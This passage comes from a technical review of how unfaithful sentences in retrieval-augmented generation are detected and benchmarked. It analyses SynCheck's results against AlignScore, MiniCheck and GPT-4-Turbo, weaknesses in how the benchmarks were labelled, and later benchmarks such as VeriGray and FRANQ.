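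Godbole and Jia also tested the checkers on RAGTruth. Their results give some idea of what would happen if models relabelled the human-labelled half of the SynCheck benchmark. The checkers consistently overestimated how often the generators made errors. Estimates from Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, one of the two best checkers, were wrong by an average of 14.4 percentage points for question answering and 15.4 for business descriptions, but by only 3.0 to 3.9 for news summaries. Some of that difference may be due to errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed.

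Two checkers with similar accuracy can produce quite different labels. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo had average balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%, but Godbole and Jia found that on 5 of 14 datasets (counting RAGTruth as four), the two agreed on fewer than half of the statements that at least one rejected. Replacing AutoAIS with another checker of similar quality could therefore change which biography sentences count as unfaithful, even if the overall share stayed the same.

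### Sizes and error rates

The table shows the test sets for both models. Wu and colleagues label one column "% Faithful Instances", but as noted earlier, it must give the share of answers with an error.

| Model | Task | Answers | Sentences | Faithful sentences | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Question answering | 150 | 1,453 | 90.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Summarisation | 150 | 692 | 91.5% | 33.3% |
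| Llama 2 7B | Data-to-text | 150 | 940 | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | FS | 500 | 1,770 | 73.6% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | F-100 | 100 | 405 | 56.8% | 67.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | F-100-anti | 100 | 349 | 53.6% | 73.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Question answering | 150 | 882 | 91.8% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Summarisation | 150 | 838 | 86.5% | 57.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Data-to-text | 150 | 1,269 | 82.7% | 88.7% |
| Mistral 7B | FS | 290 | 1,629 | 83.0% | 58.3% |
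| Mistral 7B | F-100 | 61 | 227 | 79.3% | 41.0% |
| Mistral 7B | F-100-anti | 62 | 214 | 55.1% | 62.9% |

The earlier check against the counts by Niu and colleagues covered only Llama's business descriptions, but it works for all three RAGTruth tasks and both models. Multiplying the SynCheck percentages by the number of answers and adding the training and test sets gives almost the same totals:

| Model and task | Training set | Test set | Total | RAGTruth's count of answers with errors |
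|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question answering | 839 × 54.47% = 457 | 150 × 34.67% = 52 | 509 | 510 |
| Llama 2 7B, summarisation | 793 × 48.30% = 383 | 150 × 33.33% = 50 | 433 | 434 |
| Llama 2 7B, data-to-text | 883 × 86.64% = 765 | 150 × 82.00% = 123 | 888 | 888 |
| Mistral 7B, question answering | 839 × 41.2% = 346 | 150 × 20.67% = 31 | 377 | 378 |
| Mistral 7B, summarisation | 793 × 66.83% = 530 | 150 × 57.33% = 86 | 616 | 617 |
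| Mistral 7B, data-to-text | 883 × 93.32% = 824 | 150 × 88.67% = 133 | 957 | 958 |

There is no outside count for the biographies, but the sentence figures support the same conclusion. In Llama's F-100-anti set, 162 of the 349 sentences (46.4%) are unfaithful. If 73 of the 100 biographies were faithful, the other 27 would have to contain all 162, an average of six each, but the average biography in the set has only 3.5 sentences.

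Five of the six totals are one answer short of RAGTruth's count. The rule for spans could explain this, because an answer whose only span crosses a sentence boundary may get no unfaithful labels and so appear free of errors. The small gap suggests that the rule rarely hides every error in an answer, but it doesn't show how many sentences get the wrong label in answers that have other errors.

Long spans have a more visible effect. Llama's question-answering data has 1,010 marked spans but about 1,386 unfaithful sentences across the training and test sets. A span within one sentence can make only that sentence unfaithful, so at least 376 of the sentences must get their label from a span that covers more than one sentence. One annotator decision can therefore determine several labels, and the test set contains fewer independent errors than unfaithful sentences.

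The average answer lengths that Wu and colleagues published are too high in every row. For example, they give 13.34 sentences for Llama's question-answering test set, but 1,453 sentences divided by 150 answers is 9.7. Averaging over sentences instead of answers would produce this error, because a 20-sentence answer would count 20 times.

Some test sets contain few unfaithful sentences, about 59 in Llama's summaries and 47 in Mistral's F-100 biographies, so a few wrong labels could noticeably change a detector's AUROC. The paper does not explain why Mistral has fewer biographies than Llama. The two models' sets don't cover all the same people, so comparing their error rates on the biography tasks is unreliable.

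Replacing the names affected Llama less than Mistral. Llama's share of faithful sentences fell from 56.8% with passages about the right person to 53.6% with the swapped passages, while Mistral's fell from 79.3% to 55.1%. Llama's low score on F-100 could mean that it often added facts from memory even when the passages were about the right person. But strict verdicts from AutoAIS or poor search results would also lower the score, and the published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

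### Testing detectors against another detector's verdicts

A detector's score measures how well it agrees with human labels in the three RAGTruth tasks and with AutoAIS's labels in the biography tasks. Mistakes in splitting and matching may also affect the biography labels. Some of the detectors in the comparison work much like AutoAIS, which may give them an advantage on those tasks.

The clearest case is AlignScore, which *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes as a RoBERTa language model trained on data from seven kinds of task, including entailment, fact verification and paraphrase. AutoAIS was also trained on data from those three kinds of task. AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, compares a sentence with each chunk and keeps the highest score.

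MiniCheck has less in common with AutoAIS. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), its main version was trained on 21,000 entailment examples from the ANLI dataset, which was not in AutoAIS's training data, and 14,000 synthetic examples made with GPT-4. Both models still check whether a document supports a statement, and they may misjudge the same sentences.

A simple calculation shows how much shared mistakes could matter. Suppose AutoAIS gives the wrong label to 10% of sentences, and two detectors are each wrong about 10% as well. If the first detector makes exactly the same mistakes as AutoAIS, it agrees with every label and appears to be perfect. If the second detector's mistakes are unrelated to those of AutoAIS, it agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

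0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The second detector appears to be only 82% accurate, although both are right equally often. Real detectors will fall somewhere between these extremes.

SynCheck itself could benefit, because it combines AlignScore's output with other signals and learns how to weigh them from labelled sentences. For the biographies, those labels come from AutoAIS too. Wu and colleagues trained SynCheck on F-100 for the test on FS, and on FS for the tests on F-100 and F-100-anti. If AutoAIS regularly rejects a certain kind of supported sentence, SynCheck can learn to reject it as well and score higher for doing so.

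Godbole and Jia advise anyone who builds a benchmark with an automatic checker to test the checker on human-labelled data first, including heavily paraphrased statements and statements that draw on distant parts of a long source. Wu and colleagues could have run RAGTruth's answers through the Propositionizer, AutoAIS and the matching step to measure how often the resulting sentence labels agree with the human ones, but they do not report this comparison. They average detector scores equally over the six tasks, so half of each detector's overall score depends on the machine-made labels.

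## What detectors scored on the SynCheck benchmark

Wu and colleagues compared SynCheck with six other detectors on all six tasks. SynCheck had the highest average AUROC, at 0.831 for text by Llama 2 7B and 0.867 for text by Mistral 7B. The best of the others reached 0.803 and 0.844, so the gain was 0.028 for Llama and 0.023 for Mistral. (The paper's abstract gives it as 4%, which matches the relative gain over AlignScore on Llama's text.)

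### How the other six detectors score a sentence

FLARE is a method for deciding when a RAG system should search again. It looks at the token to which the model gave the lowest probability, and Wu and colleagues used that probability as the faithfulness score of the whole sentence:

score(s) = minₜ pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability of the t-th token in the sentence. If the model writes "It is 31 metres tall" and gives "31" a probability of 0.2 and every other token at least 0.8, the sentence scores 0.2. The weakness is that a word can have a low probability simply because several others would have done as well.

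Self-RAG is a language model trained to grade RAG output by producing special critique tokens. One of these tokens rates a passage of text as fully supported, partially supported or not supported, and the score compares their probabilities:

score(s) = P(fully) / (P(partially) + P(not)).

If the three probabilities add up to 1, this ranks sentences in the same order as P(fully) alone. Wu and colleagues showed the model one sentence at a time, because including the earlier part of the answer gave slightly worse results.

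AlignScore and MiniCheck, the trained checkers from the previous section, give each sentence a graded score for how well the source supports it. They use no information from the model that wrote the sentence.

The last two detectors use a language model to list the unfaithful spans in an answer. One is GPT-4-Turbo with a prompt, and the other is the Llama 2 13B model that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on RAGTruth. A list of spans gives only a yes or no for each sentence, and the SynCheck paper doesn't explain how the lists became scores. If each sentence got 1 or 0, these two detectors were at a disadvantage against those with graded scores.

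### How SynCheck scores a sentence

SynCheck records up to ten numbers for each sentence while the model is writing. They cover four kinds of signal, each aimed at a different cause of unfaithful text.

| Signal | Numbers recorded for each sentence | Problem it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | lowest and average token probability | neither the source nor the model's memory has the answer |
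| Uncertainty | average and highest entropy; local intrinsic dimension at layers 15, 16 and 17 | the model is unsure how to use what it has |
| Context influence | average KL divergence; number of tokens where it exceeds 3 | the model writes from memory and neglects the source |
| Semantic alignment | AlignScore | the model uses the source but misreads it |

Let Pₜ(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v at position t, with the source in the prompt. The entropy at that position is

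Hₜ = −Σᵥ Pₜ(v) log Pₜ(v).

Entropy is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17.

For context influence, the model also predicts each token without the source, which gives a second distribution Qₜ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two are apart:

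KLₜ = Σᵥ Pₜ(v) log(Pₜ(v) / Qₜ(v)).

Suppose the model is about to write the year in which the Harrow Point lighthouse opened. The probability of "1874" is 0.95 with the passage in the prompt and 0.01 without it. If we treat all other tokens as a single outcome, the divergence is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.01) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.99), or about 4.2, so this token is counted among those above 3. A high value shows only that the source changed the prediction, possibly for the worse, so SynCheck also needs a check on meaning.

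Local intrinsic dimension is less familiar. It estimates in how many directions the model's internal states vary around a given point. SynCheck takes the internal state at the last token of the sentence and measures its distance to T reference states from labelled training sentences. With the distances in increasing order, d₁ to d_T,

LID = [ (1/(T − 1)) Σⱼ log(d_T / dⱼ) ]⁻¹.

(The paper prints the formula with the division outside the inverse, which changes only the scale.) Four reference points at distances 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 0.7. Four at nearly equal distances of 6, 7, 7.5 and 8 give 6.2. Wu and colleagues expected unfaithful sentences to have larger values. In early trials these three numbers didn't help with summaries or business descriptions, so SynCheck uses only the other seven for those tasks.

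A small classifier turns the numbers into one faithfulness score between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues tried logistic regression, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The neural network did best, and the scores below are for that version unless stated otherwise.

In the biography of Blanca Errázuriz mentioned earlier, the sentence that wrongly calls her a noted beauty scored 0.033, while the correct sentences on either side scored 0.954 and 0.912. The scores on one restaurant description are less convincing. The sentence that says the restaurant closes at 10 pm scored 0.594, although the record lists midnight every day. A sentence about customers complaining of rude staff and wrong orders scored 0.801, slightly above the harmless last sentence, although the record, as Wu and colleagues print it, contains only one review, which makes no such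 complaint.

### Results by task

Each cell gives the AUROC for Llama's text first and Mistral's second.

| Detector | Question answering | Summarisation | Data-to-text | FS | F-100 | F-100-anti | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.631 / 0.539 | 0.527 / 0.603 | 0.532 / 0.463 | 0.649 / 0.690 | 0.694 / 0.798 | 0.677 / 0.638 | 0.618 / 0.622 |
| Self-RAG critique token | 0.506 / 0.588 | 0.534 / 0.578 | 0.604 / 0.529 | 0.565 / 0.564 | 0.767 / 0.870 | 0.784 / 0.838 | 0.627 / 0.661 |
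| Spans, GPT-4-Turbo | 0.705 / 0.775 | 0.773 / 0.830 | 0.794 / 0.827 | 0.630 / 0.529 | 0.548 / 0.648 | 0.506 / 0.431 | 0.659 / 0.673 |
| Spans, fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | 0.734 / 0.641 | 0.688 / 0.716 | 0.842 / 0.872 | 0.552 / 0.555 | 0.660 / 0.660 | 0.657 / 0.704 | 0.689 / 0.691 |
| AlignScore | 0.772 / 0.875 | 0.768 / 0.829 | 0.679 / 0.731 | 0.791 / 0.804 | 0.897 / 0.956 | 0.886 / 0.871 | 0.799 / 0.844 |
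| MiniCheck | 0.788 / 0.824 | 0.778 / 0.874 | 0.813 / 0.832 | 0.736 / 0.761 | 0.833 / 0.852 | 0.869 / 0.880 | 0.803 / 0.837 |
| SynCheck | 0.833 / 0.887 | 0.787 / 0.829 | 0.785 / 0.856 | 0.764 / 0.773 | 0.918 / 0.972 | 0.896 / 0.883 | 0.831 / 0.867 |

The trained checkers score much higher than the signals that RAG systems already used. FLARE and the critique token average between 0.62 and 0.66, and on the three RAGTruth tasks they are often close to chance. FLARE may do poorly there partly because RAGTruth's models sampled their words with varying amounts of randomness, so an unlikely token could be an accident of sampling. In the biographies, the model always took the most probable token, and FLARE did somewhat better.

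SynCheck's lead over the trained checkers is much less secure. It came first in seven of the 12 combinations of task and model, by between 0.003 and 0.045, and lost the other five by between 0.016 and 0.057. Averaging the human-labelled and machine-labelled tasks separately shows where the overall lead comes from:

| Detector | Human labels, Llama | Human labels, Mistral | Machine labels, Llama | Machine labels, Mistral |
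|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.740 | 0.812 | 0.858 | 0.877 |
| MiniCheck | 0.793 | 0.843 | 0.813 | 0.831 |
| SynCheck | 0.802 | 0.857 | 0.859 | 0.876 |

On human labels, SynCheck beats MiniCheck by only about 0.01. On the machine-labelled biographies, it ties with AlignScore. Its overall average is higher because it does well on both halves, while MiniCheck and AlignScore are each clearly weaker on one. That consistency is useful for someone who has to check several kinds of text, but it doesn't mean SynCheck is better on any one kind. The tie also calls for caution because AlignScore resembles the model that labelled the biographies and is one of SynCheck's own inputs.

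The test sets are too small to reliably distinguish scores that differ by 0.01. Llama's summaries contain about 59 unfaithful sentences, so SynCheck's score of 0.787 on them has a standard error of roughly 0.036, by a standard approximation. Comparing two detectors on the same sentences removes some of that noise, but probably not enough to distinguish 0.787 from MiniCheck's 0.778. The standard deviations that Wu and colleagues report, all 0.008 or less, measure only the variation between training runs.

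### Why AlignScore fails on business descriptions

AlignScore's AUROC drops to 0.679 on Llama's business descriptions and 0.731 on Mistral's. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fine details in the records, such as locations, ratings and numbers, and to AlignScore's training on texts more like those in the other tasks. But MiniCheck wasn't trained on these records either, and it reached 0.813 and 0.832, so the weakness is specific to AlignScore rather than shared by general-purpose checkers as a group.

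The fine-tuned span extractor did best on this task, with 0.842 and 0.872, ahead of SynCheck's 0.785 and 0.856. It was trained on thousands of RAGTruth responses in which annotators had marked this same kind of error. It could also have learned from them that an empty field does not mean "no", a rule that a checker without that training would lack. The extractor did not generalize to new kinds of text, and its AUROC on the FS biographies was about 0.55, close to chance.

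### GPT-4-Turbo on the swapped biographies

GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.705 and 0.830 on the human-labelled tasks but only 0.506 and 0.431 on F-100-anti, where the passages describe one famous person's life under another's name. The drop is probably due to the model's own knowledge, which would mislead it about swapped passages such as the earlier ones on Marie Curie.

Later models do make this kind of mistake. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B, to describe every inconsistency in a set of 1,405 summaries. The best F1 score was 0.67. One of the two main causes of error was that the models accepted correct facts that the source did not contain, because those facts agreed with what the models already knew. (The other was that they reported details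 missing from the summary as inconsistencies, despite instructions to check only what the summary did include.)

The prompt may have encouraged GPT-4-Turbo to use its own knowledge. For the biographies, Wu and colleagues asked it to find any "hallucinated (invented or incorrect) parts" in the answer. They supplied the passages but did not tell it to judge the answer only against them, and a sentence calling Marie Curie a sprinter is factually incorrect even if the passages support it.

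Neither explanation fully covers the FS biographies, where GPT-4-Turbo scored only 0.630 and 0.529. Many of those people are obscure, so the model would have had little knowledge of them to rely on. Labelling errors could be part of the reason, because a correct verdict from GPT-4-Turbo counted against it wherever the automatic label was wrong. However, label errors unrelated to the detector's verdicts pull an AUROC towards 0.5, not below it.

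GPT-4-Turbo's score of 0.431 is uncertain. For a yes-or-no detector, it would mean flagging faithful sentences about 14 percentage points more often than unfaithful ones. With 214 sentences, that is about two standard errors from chance, even if every sentence is treated as independent. The safest reading is that GPT-4-Turbo, prompted this way, could not tell faithful from unfaithful sentences in F-100-anti. Rerunning it with a prompt that ruled out outside knowledge, on a sample with human labels, would show how much of the failure was due to the model rather than the prompt or the labels.

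### Which signals matter

Wu and colleagues removed one kind of signal at a time and retrained the classifier.

| Version of SynCheck | Average AUROC, Llama | Average AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| All signals | 0.831 | 0.867 |
| Without likelihood | 0.825 | 0.859 |
| Without uncertainty | 0.819 | 0.859 |
| Without context influence | 0.809 | 0.848 |
| Without AlignScore | 0.751 | 0.798 |

AlignScore contributes far more to SynCheck than any other signal does. Without it, SynCheck scores 0.799, below the 0.844 that AlignScore scores alone, even though SynCheck's classifier is trained on labelled data. Adding the signals from inside the generator raises AlignScore's average by 0.032 for Llama and 0.023 for Mistral. Nearly all of that gain comes from the business descriptions and, for Llama, the question-answering task.

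On FS, however, adding them lowered the scores, and AlignScore alone beat SynCheck by 0.027 for Llama and 0.031 for Mistral. A likely reason is that SynCheck's classifier for FS was trained on F-100, which has only 405 sentences for Llama and 227 for Mistral, all about very famous people. Weights fitted to those biographies may not work well for people the language model has learned little about.

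### Training on one task and testing on another

SynCheck has an advantage over most of its rivals because its classifier learned from labelled sentences from the task it is tested on, or at least the same kind of task. To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues trained it on one task and tested it on others, using text generated by Llama.

| Trained on | Tested on FS | Tested on question answering | Tested on summarisation | Tested on data-to-text |
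|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS | 0.764 | 0.817 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Question answering | 0.763 | 0.833 | 0.733 | 0.748 |
| Summarisation | 0.787 | 0.762 | 0.787 | 0.670 |
| Data-to-text | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.735 | 0.785 |
| AlignScore, for comparison | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.679 |
| MiniCheck, for comparison | 0.736 | 0.788 | 0.778 | 0.813 |

(The 0.764 for FS on FS is the same as the main result, so it presumably comes from the classifier trained on F-100.)

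Wu and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on one task often transfer decently to others, and the question-answering column supports this. Averaged over the 12 cases where the training and test tasks differ, SynCheck scores 0.758. On the same four test tasks, AlignScore and MiniCheck, used without further training, average 0.753 and 0.779. A user with no labelled sentences from the task at hand would therefore have done slightly better with MiniCheck, which also needs no access to the generator.

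SynCheck transfers better between generators than between tasks. Wu and colleagues ran answers written by other models through Llama 2 7B and used its internal signals in place of those from the model that wrote the answer. This makes the method applicable to commercial models, which usually don't expose those signals. The average AUROC was 0.821 for text by Llama 2 13B, 0.805 for Llama 2 70B and 0.855 for Mistral 7B. The Mistral average was only 0.012 lower than with Mistral's own signals, but the drop reached 0.077 on business descriptions. There are no AlignScore or MiniCheck results for the two larger Llama models, so it is unknown whether SynCheck keeps its lead on their text.

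### How fair was the comparison?

Labelled data wouldn't have raised AlignScore's AUROC, because rescaling a single score leaves the order of the sentences unchanged. SynCheck used the labels to learn how to weigh several signals against each other. A fairer comparison would have been with another combination, such as AlignScore and MiniCheck fed into the same classifier. Each was strong where the other was weak, so even averaging their scores might have done well, as averaging did in the TRUE collection.

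Picking the best of three classifiers by their test scores also makes SynCheck look slightly better than it is. On Mistral's text, logistic regression averaged 0.837 and boosted trees 0.825, both below AlignScore's 0.844, and only the neural network scored higher.

The fine-tuned span extractor, however, was trained on more human-labelled RAGTruth data than SynCheck was, so the comparison is fair where it scored lower, on question answering and summaries. The one exception is that it could only output yes or no, which put it at a disadvantage.

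Wu and colleagues also used the scores to choose among several complete answers from Llama, keeping the one with the best average score. They then used an automatic checker to measure the share of propositions that the source supported. Across four tasks, that share was 60.0% when they chose by token likelihood, 61.9% with AlignScore and 63.5% with SynCheck. It reached 70.1% on the same tasks with their decoding method, which intervenes during generation by backing up at the first suspect sentence and searching for better continuations. Over all six tasks, the method also shortened Llama's answers from an average of 9.8 propositions to 6.3.

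### Has the ranking held?

No later study appears to have run newer detectors on all six tasks. The closest comparisons use RAGTruth, the human-labelled half, with their own choice of answers and units to score. Kaman (2026), in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, scored 1,350 test answers, including the same 900 Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B answers that Wu and colleagues used. Each unit is a link between two content words that are close together in a sentence's grammar. A link counts as unfaithful if either word lies in a span that RAGTruth's annotators marked. By this rule, 7.4% of the 201,782 links are unfaithful.

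Kaman's detector combines three kinds of evidence: the generator's confidence in the answer and ten alternative answers, an entailment model's comparison of each sentence with the source, and the sentence's consistency with the alternatives. It needs no labels. The detector weights each kind by how much evidence it provides, so if the entailment model finds that the source neither supports nor contradicts a sentence, the other two kinds determine the result.

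The table shows these results alongside those of Wu and colleagues on the RAGTruth tasks and those from Bouke's 2026 comparison on 1,591 RAGTruth sentences. The columns use different texts and units, so only the ranking within each column is meaningful.

| Kind of detector | Wu and colleagues, Llama / Mistral | Bouke, sentences | Kaman, links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.563 / 0.535 | 0.657 | 0.610 |
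| Standard entailment model | not tested | 0.721 | 0.767 |
| MiniCheck | 0.793 / 0.843 | 0.831 | not tested |
| Several signals combined | 0.802 / 0.857 | not tested | 0.793 |
| Language model as judge | 0.757 / 0.811 | 0.853 | not tested |

The lower part of the 2024 ranking has held up. Token probabilities are still the weakest signal, checking against the source works much better, and combining signals adds a little more. Kaman's combination beat entailment alone by 0.026, about as much as SynCheck gained over its best rival. The pattern across tasks is also similar, with Kaman's combination helping most on business descriptions, by 0.074 to 0.096, and scoring slightly below entailment alone on question answering.

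Kaman's results also bear on fairness. The label-free method scored only 0.009 below a classifier trained on labelled links from the same evidence, and only 0.005 above a plain average of the three signals. Labels therefore added little once the signals were combined, at least for these links. SynCheck's weaker results on unfamiliar tasks also suggest that weights learned from one kind of text can be worse than no learned weights at all.

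The ranking of language models as judges has changed most. In Bouke's comparison, a judge that gave graded scores beat MiniCheck, whereas GPT-4-Turbo had trailed it in 2024. Chen and colleagues also found that prompted judges could now compete with detectors trained on labelled data, and they credited better models and a carefully written prompt. GPT-4-Turbo's low position on the SynCheck benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, especially because it gave only spans, not graded scores.

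Training on the task still helps. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unfaithful answers, compared detectors on whole RAGTruth responses. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted without fine-tuning, had AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.888 across tasks. A fine-tuned judge based on Qwen3 4B, a far smaller open model, reached 0.918 to 0.935. On every task, it also beat the best classifier built on a model's internal signals, by 0.055 to 0.090. These scores are for whole responses, so they can't be compared with SynCheck's sentence scores, but they suggest that a small model fine-tuned to read the source and the answer together would now be the strongest competitor on the RAGTruth tasks.

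## Sentences that do not fit a yes-or-no label

The benchmarks described so far label every sentence as either faithful or unfaithful, but some sentences fit neither label well. For example, a news article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a machine-written summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so they would consider the summary supported by the article, but readers who don't know this would think the summary added a claim.

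*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts sentences that do not fit a yes-or-no label in a separate category. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each proposition two labels, one for faithfulness and one for truth.

### Seven labels for a summary sentence

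Ding and colleagues define their labels using the source document D, knowledge of the outside world E, and the sentence s. D ⊨ s means that the document alone is enough to establish the sentence. They assume that D and E never contradict each other.

| Label | Condition | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in s | a close paraphrase of the article | 63% |
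| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not Explicitly-Supported | two athletics championships had no bidding process; the summary remarks that the later one was not the first | 13% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | José Aldo is defending his title for the eighth time; the summary gives the eighth defence to his opponent | about 3% |
| Fabricated | D establishes neither s nor ¬s, and adding E does not establish s | five holes-in-one in a day equalled a record; the summary says one golfer tied it with his two | 11% |
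| Out-Dependent | D does not establish s, but D and E together do | six green jackets become six Masters wins | 8% |
| Ambiguous | different readings lead to different labels | a factory "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where the year may date the protests or the move | under 1% |
| No-Fact | s makes no factual claim | an offer to tell the reader more | the rest |

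The Out-Dependent label covers true but unsupported details as well as harmless interpretation. In the lighthouse example, the true sentence "Its tower is white" would be Out-Dependent if a reliable website confirmed it, and "Its tower is red" would be Fabricated. Both sentences add a colour that the source does not mention, so the choice between the two labels depends on whether the colour is correct and whether an annotator can find the evidence. A true detail that no website mentions would probably be labelled Fabricated.

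The VeriGray benchmark has 2,044 labelled sentences from 412 summaries. To build it, Ding and colleagues took documents and summaries from a benchmark that Bao, Li and colleagues introduced in *FaithBench* (2024), discarded the old labels, and added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

Two graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences, after training and a quiz on difficult cases. If the document alone didn't support a sentence, they searched the web, and they had to cite a reliable page for every Out-Dependent label. A second annotator then reviewed each label. Five language models also evaluated the sentences outside the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous classes, and the annotators reconsidered any label that conflicted with a model's verdict. This last step adapts a method from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025). Ding and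 colleagues give no agreement rate, but even a high rate would not have shown that two people reach the same label independently, because the second annotator was reviewing existing labels.

How a benchmark counts uncertain sentences matters most for the newest models in the set. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were Contradicting or Fabricated, and another 15% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Its error rate is about 21% if a benchmark counts these uncertain sentences as errors and 6% if it doesn't. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate of clear errors, at 29%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest, at 3%. These rates probably don't carry over to ordinary news articles, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult documents.

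### Detectors on VeriGray

Most detectors have no verdict equivalent to Out-Dependent. For the main comparison, Ding and colleagues therefore removed the uncertain sentences and those with no factual claim, then merged the remaining labels into faithful and unfaithful. Recall and precision in the table are for unfaithful sentences, and all figures are percentages.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision | Ranking loss, all sentences |
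|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with saved web pages | 81.4 | 69.3 | 66.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 67.9 | 61.1 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.9 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 33.7 |
| Lynx 70B, a fine-tuned judge | 67.2 | 40.8 | 54.4 | 42.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 61.8 | 27.9 | 55.2 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2 | 23.0 | 86.8 | 43.4 |
| ReDeEP | 57.6 | 67.9 | 19.2 | 43.0 |

MiniCheck, one of the strongest detectors on the SynCheck benchmark, missed 72% of the unfaithful sentences here. Part of the gap could come from a poorly chosen threshold, which doesn't affect AUROC.

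GPT-5's lead also calls for caution because GPT-5 was one of the five models whose objections prompted annotators to recheck their labels. Seo and colleagues had excluded models that helped with their own annotation from the comparison to avoid this kind of bias. The saved web pages were also unusually easy to search because the annotators had collected them for Out-Dependent sentences.

The ranking loss puts the uncertain sentences back into the evaluation. Ding and colleagues order the labels from least to most faithful: Contradicting, Fabricated, Ambiguous, No-Fact, Out-Dependent, Implicitly-Supported, Explicitly-Supported. They then calculate how often the detector misorders two sentences, across all pairs with different labels, counting ties as half. With only two labels, this would equal 1 − AUROC.

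Because of the ties, a detector that outputs only yes or no can't reach a loss of zero. With the shares in the first table, a detector that passed every supported sentence and flagged everything else would have a loss of about 18%. The best result, 32.6%, is about 15 points above that, a smaller gap than the loss alone suggests.

The language models rarely identified Out-Dependent sentences and usually labeled them as supported. Their Explicitly-Supported labels were more useful. A user who accepted only the sentences that GPT-5 with web pages labeled Explicitly-Supported would have kept more than 60% of the text, with errors in fewer than 4% of the accepted sentences.

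### How earlier benchmarks handled ambiguity

Ding and colleagues compared VeriGray with ten earlier benchmarks and found that seven did not account for ambiguity from either outside knowledge or unclear wording. One benchmark, from 2021, covered outside knowledge, but its summaries came from models that are now very old. Another, AmbiFC, covered only ambiguous wording. Counting RAGTruth among the seven is a little harsh, because its *implicit_true* tag marks unsupported details that are probably true.

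FaithBench was the only one to cover both kinds, though Ding and colleagues consider its definitions too vague. Bao and colleagues call a hallucination "benign" if it goes beyond the source in a way that readers would accept, such as saying that Tesla makes the Model S when the source gives the price of "Tesla's Model S". "Questionable" hallucinations are open to dispute, such as turning a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes into almost 3 hours, and "unwanted" ones are clear errors. To save annotators from labelling obvious cases, Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries by ten models and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing noisy passages left 660 summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.748 for consistent and unwanted summaries but 0.58 on a scale that also included questionable ones,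 even after the annotators had discussed their differences. No detector had a balanced accuracy above 58%, but the selection rule makes low scores likely, because at least one detector must be wrong whenever the five disagree about a summary. The labels also contain some mistakes. For example, all the annotators accepted a summary that dated a literary prize to 2014, although working out the year from the article requires knowing when the prize's 46th year was.

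### Labelling truth and faithfulness separately

Fadeeva and colleagues built their dataset to test FRANQ, a method for estimating whether a claim in a RAG answer is true. They used 76 questions, 44 from RAGTruth and 32 technical ones written by GPT-4, such as how solar power generates electricity. They kept a RAGTruth question only if Llama 3B made at least two false claims in answering it.

Each model received three Wikipedia passages with the question. The prompt asked for equal numbers of details from the passages and from the model's own knowledge, so a model that followed its instructions would probably have a high rate of unsupported propositions.

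GPT-4o split the answers into propositions, and a version of GPT-4o with web search labelled each one for faithfulness and truth. Six student volunteers then rechecked the propositions labelled false or unverifiable. For Llama 3B, only about 160 of these 359 propositions kept a label other than "true", so the automatic labels had greatly overstated the number of errors.

Fadeeva and colleagues' July 2026 version covers four models. The last column of this table follows from the others. If 91.0% of propositions are true and 62.6% are unfaithful, at least 53.6% must be both.

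| Model | Propositions | Faithful | Unfaithful | True | False | Unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1,782 | 37.3% | 62.6% | 91.0% | 5.8% | at least 53.6% |
| Falcon 3B | 1,548 | 38.2% | 61.5% | 91.4% | 6.0% | at least 52.9% |
| Llama 8B | 800 | 34.6% | 64.6% | 89.4% | 5.0% | at least 54.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 800 | 44.7% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 5.7% | at least 43.3% |

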